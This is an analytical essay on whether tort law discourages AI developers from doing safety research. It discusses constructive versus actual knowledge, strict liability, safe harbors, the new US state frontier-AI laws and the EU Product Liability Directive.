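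The company also has to reconsider when new evidence arrives. It can drop the safeguard if better studies show that the danger was exaggerated. But if users report the injuries that a discarded estimate predicted, the company can no longer rely on its earlier reasons for discarding that estimate. If it runs the chatbot on its own servers, it can then add a safeguard or switch off the feature. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people can keep running the unsafe version. A company that plans to publish the weights therefore has a stronger reason to resolve a doubtful result before release.

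## Whether the rule discourages safety research

The company in the medicine example would have been safer in court if it had never run its tests, because leaving out the safeguard was careless only in light of the company's own estimate. Judge Inglis saw the same paradox in *Baker*. If companies respond by doing less research, the superior-knowledge rule could leave the public less protected than it would be without the rule.

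### Immunity for ignorance

The fullest version of this objection comes from the law on toxic chemicals. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) reported that more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research, and attributed this partly to the courts. A worker who develops cancer must produce scientific evidence that the manufacturer's product can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, it can usually avoid liability, because plaintiffs and governments rarely do the research instead. The US government took six to eight years to study whether a chemical causes cancer in animals, and had finished only 308 of the 594 studies that agencies had requested.

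Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" and pairs it with a "penalty for knowledge." A company that tests its product and finds a danger gives plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. Thorough testing does not reliably protect the company. Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research was state of the art, but plaintiffs can often choose a state whose courts do not, and a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short.

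She criticizes only gaps that a reasonable investment could fill. No company could afford to answer some questions. For example, a laboratory would need about six million rodents to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million.

Margaret Berger, another law professor, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. Both she and Wagner wanted to relieve plaintiffs of proving causation when a company had not tested its product properly. According to Pierce's *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, Wagner's proposal would require a plaintiff to prove inadequate testing, foreseeable exposure and a serious illness that the product might have caused. The company would then be liable unless it proved that the product was harmless or had not caused the illness. A company that had done comprehensive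 tests and found its product safe would be immune. Berger would also have made managers, directors and shareholders personally liable without limit.

Pierce agrees that the law deters testing but thinks these remedies would do more harm than the problem they address, because courts are bad at judging how much testing is enough. He imagines a man with cancer who has drunk orange juice and coffee every morning for ten years. Both contain substances that cause cancer in animals, so the man could sue the sellers, who would have to prove that they had tested their drinks adequately. A basic laboratory test cost less than $10,000 at the time, while the research and testing behind a new drug averaged an estimated $231 million, and a jury would have little to help it decide where between those figures adequate testing lies.

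The immunity is weaker for many AI products than for chemicals. Wagner notes that causation is easier to prove when an injury appears immediately or can be traced to one substance. A chat log records exactly what a chatbot told someone, while a tumor does not show which chemical caused it. The developer of the medicine chatbot could therefore lose a case even if it had never tested for dangerous drug combinations.

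Publishing a model's weights is riskier than keeping the model on the developer's own servers, but it also makes causation harder to prove. Ramakrishnan points out that the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the criminals used. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, it could have logged the criminals' requests, and those logs would be evidence against it.

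### Why the problem may be worse for AI

Ramakrishnan accepts that companies have reasons to avoid bad news even when nobody can sue them, since it may damage their reputation or attract scrutiny. The prospect of a lawsuit strengthens those reasons. A test that reveals a danger helps a plaintiff prove that the product can cause the injury and that the company knew it could. If the plaintiff proves the company knew, the court can award punitive damages on top of compensation, while a company that never ran the test may be able to argue that it was merely careless.

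Ramakrishnan gives two reasons to worry more about AI developers than about other manufacturers. First, frontier developers face much weaker regulation. Regulators of cars, chemicals and consumer goods can demand information, set standards or order recalls, which offsets some of the temptation for manufacturers not to look for risks. Second, society depends unusually heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks, because so much of the expertise and technology is inside a few companies. Researchers still poorly understand some of the gravest dangers, such as models that evade human control or help people make biological weapons. Ramakrishnan thinks learning more about these dangers is plausibly the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and he finds it disturbing that tort law may hinder it.

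He predicts this from the companies' incentives and does not claim to have found a developer that cut its testing for fear of being sued. Even at Meta, it is unclear whether the amount of research fell. But the prediction is plausible enough to take seriously, and outsiders would have trouble finding out that a company had decided not to do certain research.

### What the company ought to have found

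The standard economic model of when liability encourages a company to investigate risks is in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes the result: negligence law may or may not produce the right amount of research, depending on the details of the rule, including whether a court judges the company's decision to become informed as well as the care it took.

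Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI feature is dangerous. If it is, it will cause $100 million of harm, which a $20 million safeguard would prevent. A $2 million test would settle whether the feature is dangerous. Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million, so a company that knows no more can reasonably decline to spend $20 million on the safeguard. With the test, the company needs the safeguard only if the result is bad, and the expected cost is

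$2 million + 10% × $20 million = $4 million

Testing therefore saves society $6 million. Whether it also saves the company money depends on what the court counts as knowledge.

| | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to society | $10 million | $4 million |
| Company's expected cost if only actual knowledge counts | $0 | $4 million |
| Company's expected cost if constructive knowledge also counts | $10 million | $4 million |

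If only actual knowledge counts, a company that skips the test is never negligent and saves $4 million. If the court also asks what a reasonable company would have discovered, that company is liable whenever the feature turns out to be dangerous, so paying for the test is the cheaper choice.

English and American courts apply the second rule. In *Stokes*, Swanwick held that a prudent employer had to act on what it ought to have known, and *Borel* required manufacturers to test their products. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a rule that courts do not use.

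The second rule restores the incentive only if injured people can win without the test results. An untested company expects to pay $10 million times their chance of winning, so testing is cheaper only when that chance is more than 40 percent. A company may also fear that a jury will misread its test records and hold it liable even though it acted on them. If that risk adds $3 million to the expected cost of testing, the chance has to be more than 70 percent. Wagner's chemical manufacturers did no research because injured people had almost no chance of winning without it.

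The court must also be able to recognize that a reasonable company would have run the test. That is easy for a medicine chatbot, because any pharmacist could name drug combinations to check. It is much harder for original research, because a jury could hardly find a developer careless for failing to invent a new method of detecting deception in its models. A developer that skips such research therefore has no constructive knowledge of what the research would have revealed, while one that does it gains actual knowledge and must act on it.

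The objection is fairly weak for routine testing, which the law already expects, and much stronger for research that goes beyond it. Unfortunately, society most needs frontier developers to do that further research. Even then, the penalty for finding a danger is smaller than it first appears. The company in the example has to buy a $20 million safeguard, not pay $100 million, and it may gain a better product and avoid a scandal.

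Insurance can again weaken the incentive to do safety research. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer to buy insurance while neither it nor its insurer knows how dangerous its product is, because a bad test result would raise its costs for insurance and precautions. Their model assumes that courts never make mistakes, so the effect does not depend on fear of unfair verdicts. The effect would be smaller if insurers required test results before setting a price.

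### Testing as evidence of care

Companies also do research because it helps them in court. OpenAI, for example, relied on its tests of GPT-4o in its answer to the Raines. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that careful documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. It cites a study of nuclear security whose authors consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and concluded that good records of governance can significantly reduce liability and make insurance and financing easier to obtain. Aircraft software must meet a standard that requires documentation throughout the software's life, and the paper argues that this has helped the industry innovate by making liability more predictable.

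These examples only partly support the reply. Nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers work under regulators who require records, so none can gain an advantage by keeping fewer. A company can also keep extensive records and still avoid a test whose result it fears. The same paper describes how Japan's nuclear industry overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while formally complying with its procedures.

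Test records help a company defend itself if it responded sensibly to the results, but they help the plaintiff if it did nothing. Managers therefore have little to fear from ordering tests if they expect to act on the results, but they may prefer not to know the results if they suspect the company can't afford the remedy.

### Strict liability as an alternative

Under strict liability, the company in the example would pay for the $100 million of harm whether or not it was careless. It would expect to lose $10 million without the test and $4 million with it, so it would test even if no jury could have blamed it for skipping the test. This is the best argument for strict liability here, because it encourages original research that a constructive knowledge rule does not. In Shavell's model, strict liability also leads companies to do the right amount of research, though the model leaves out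 insurance.

Weil doubts that negligence law can do much about frontier AI and favors strict liability. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability in the worst cases. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developers have access to the evidence.

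The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. It defines that harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from a single event or build up over 12 months. Developers that publish a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm. Companies and individuals that only use a model would be exempt.

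A developer's knowledge would still matter in most cases. The medicine chatbot's 250 serious injuries a year are below the threshold, and so are nearly all the deaths in the current chatbot suits. Plaintiffs in these cases would still rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place. The bill could even discourage a developer from counting scattered incidents, because it adds up injuries over 12 months and the total might show that the developer had reached the threshold.

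Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. A plaintiff who did not need to prove carelessness would still want the company's internal records, because they could justify punitive damages and persuade a jury to award more for pain and suffering. The use of the asbestos documents in *Fischer* supports this view. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but compensation alone may not deter enough carelessness.

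He also argues that strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to a company, because the plaintiff needs little else. A developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights would gain from publishing them, because misuse would be harder to trace. Under negligence law, it would have to weigh that gain against the risk that a jury would find the release careless, but under strict liability it would not. The argument is good for open weights but weaker for chatbots, because their logs often record what happened.

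His argument about bankruptcy is more damaging to the model bill. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing. On this view, the bill applies strict liability to the disasters for which strict liability works least well. The institute starts from the opposite premise, that frontier AI is too dangerous for reasonable care to make it safe.

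Strict liability would also reduce what the public learns about companies, because plaintiffs who don't have to prove negligence have less reason to investigate how a company made its decisions. What such investigations find can lead to reforms. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawsuits have helped prompt car recalls, and much of what the public knows about the asbestos and tobacco companies came from plaintiffs' lawyers. Plaintiffs seeking punitive damages would still have some reason to investigate, but a company that settled every claim promptly might never have to disclose its internal records.

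### Privilege and safe harbors

Lawmakers could instead keep some safety research out of court. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does this for hospitals. Analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to specialist organizations are privileged, but patients' medical records are not. Federal law also bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. A similar law could protect a frontier developer's analysis of its own failures while leaving its usage logs and chat records available to plaintiffs.

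American courts have been reluctant to create such a privilege themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The court thought companies had enough other reasons to hold routine safety reviews, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. That reasoning is convincing for safety meetings on a ship, but less so for expensive research into dangers that no court would have expected the company to find.

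A privilege would put victims at a disadvantage. The medicine company's logs would still show which drugs people had asked about, but the plaintiff would have to hire experts to repeat the analysis the safety team had already done, and would find it harder to prove that managers had seen the result. Companies would also have an incentive to label ordinary engineering work as protected analysis, much as tobacco companies put lawyers in charge of research.

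A safe harbor, which protects a company that meets stated conditions, could be narrower than a privilege. For example, a legislature could rule out punitive damages when a developer promptly reports a danger to a regulator and takes reasonable steps to deal with it. Injured people would still receive compensation, and their lawyers would still see the research. This seems better than a privilege because it removes the part of the penalty that depends most on actual knowledge without hiding that knowledge. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a prompt report and a reasonable response, and companies might overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports.

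Wagner's more generous protection, full immunity for well-tested products, would leave people uncompensated when good tests missed a danger. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests that developers might accept rigorous, certified safety practices in return for a cap on liability, and points to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry would owe after an accident. Victims or taxpayers would still have to bear any harm above the cap.

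Another approach is to penalize ignorance. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could order extra damages against a developer that harms someone and either failed to look for such incidents or never hired independent investigators. Directors could also be personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe after omitting a safety precaution that a comparable developer used. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, likewise wants liability rules to make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's proposal for a "knowledge remedy," under which a court could order a company to pay for research into the effects of its products.

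Ramakrishnan does not think such changes would be enough. If a disaster would bankrupt a company anyway, the company has little reason to fear extra damages. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks in advance and must give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

### What the new state laws require

Three states have begun to do this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal deployment. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is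 an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires published frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

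These laws make it harder for a developer to plead ignorance. A developer that must assess catastrophic risks can't plausibly tell a jury that no reasonable company would have looked for them. Its published framework and incident reports will also help establish what it knew and when. Ramakrishnan notes that the risks covered in California and New York include a model doing, without meaningful human oversight, something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, so a developer would struggle to call such behavior unforeseeable.

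The laws are much less useful for ordinary injuries. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The medicine chatbot injures people in separate conversations, so the company would probably not have to report its finding. The fines are also small. In the earlier example, a company saved $4 million by avoiding the test, so a $1 million fine alone would not change its decision.

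Reporting duties can also penalize knowledge. Wagner (2004) observed that regulators often fail to require companies to assess the harm they may be causing, and then impose further regulation on those that do. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may have less to report than one with good monitoring. Illinois's audits could help, because an auditor can check whether a developer looked properly for problems as well as whether it reported those it found. How much they help will depend on whether auditors may question a developer's choice of tests or only check that it followed its own framework.

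### How findings travel

A safety finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Reports to some other recipients are not protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers.

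A dispute at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

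The public evidence does not show which account is right. A developer has good reason to control sensitive information, since a description of a model's weaknesses could help criminals exploit them. But outside evaluators can't check a company's safety claims if its staff are unsure what they may discuss. METR is a private nonprofit, so SB 53's list of protected recipients does not obviously cover it.

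Discouraging such conversations would do little to protect a developer in court. If a researcher employed to look for dangers finds one and tells nobody, the company may still have actual knowledge of it, as the employer in *Stokes* did through its doctor. The company would also be less likely to fix the problem. Written rules on what staff may share with evaluators, agreed before testing starts, would protect the company's secrets with less harm to safety.

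### The European approach

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive combines strict liability with a duty to disclose evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer therefore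 can't count on winning just because it has no test results to hand over.

The directive still lets manufacturers avoid liability by proving that, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, no one could have discovered the defect while the product was under their control. For software, that period can continue after the sale if the manufacturer still supplies updates. Member states may exclude this defense in some circumstances.

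The leading case on this defense is *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the previous directive. Under the British statute, the defense depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect." The European Commission argued that this wording turned an objective test into one based on what a reasonable producer would do. The Court of Justice agreed that the test was objective. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge, not on industry customs or what a particular producer knew. But that knowledge must have been accessible when the product was put into circulation. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would misapply the statute.

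The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, illustrated accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could not be expected to know of it. Research that a rival keeps in its laboratory is even less accessible, so one AI developer's unpublished finding should not defeat another's defense.

It would be strange to let a developer argue that nobody could have discovered a defect that its own staff had found. A developer that did not look is usually no better off, because the defense depends on whether the defect was discoverable. If existing methods could have revealed the chatbot's mistakes with medicines, the company is liable whether or not it used them.

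A developer can still be worse off for discovering a defect when no method of detecting it exists yet. A developer that does nothing can rely on the defense, while one that invents a method and finds a defect loses it, at least for products still under its control. This affects far less research than a rule based on actual knowledge would, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. But it does affect some of the original research that only frontier developers can do, so Europe will need safety regulation as well as liability to make sure someone does it.
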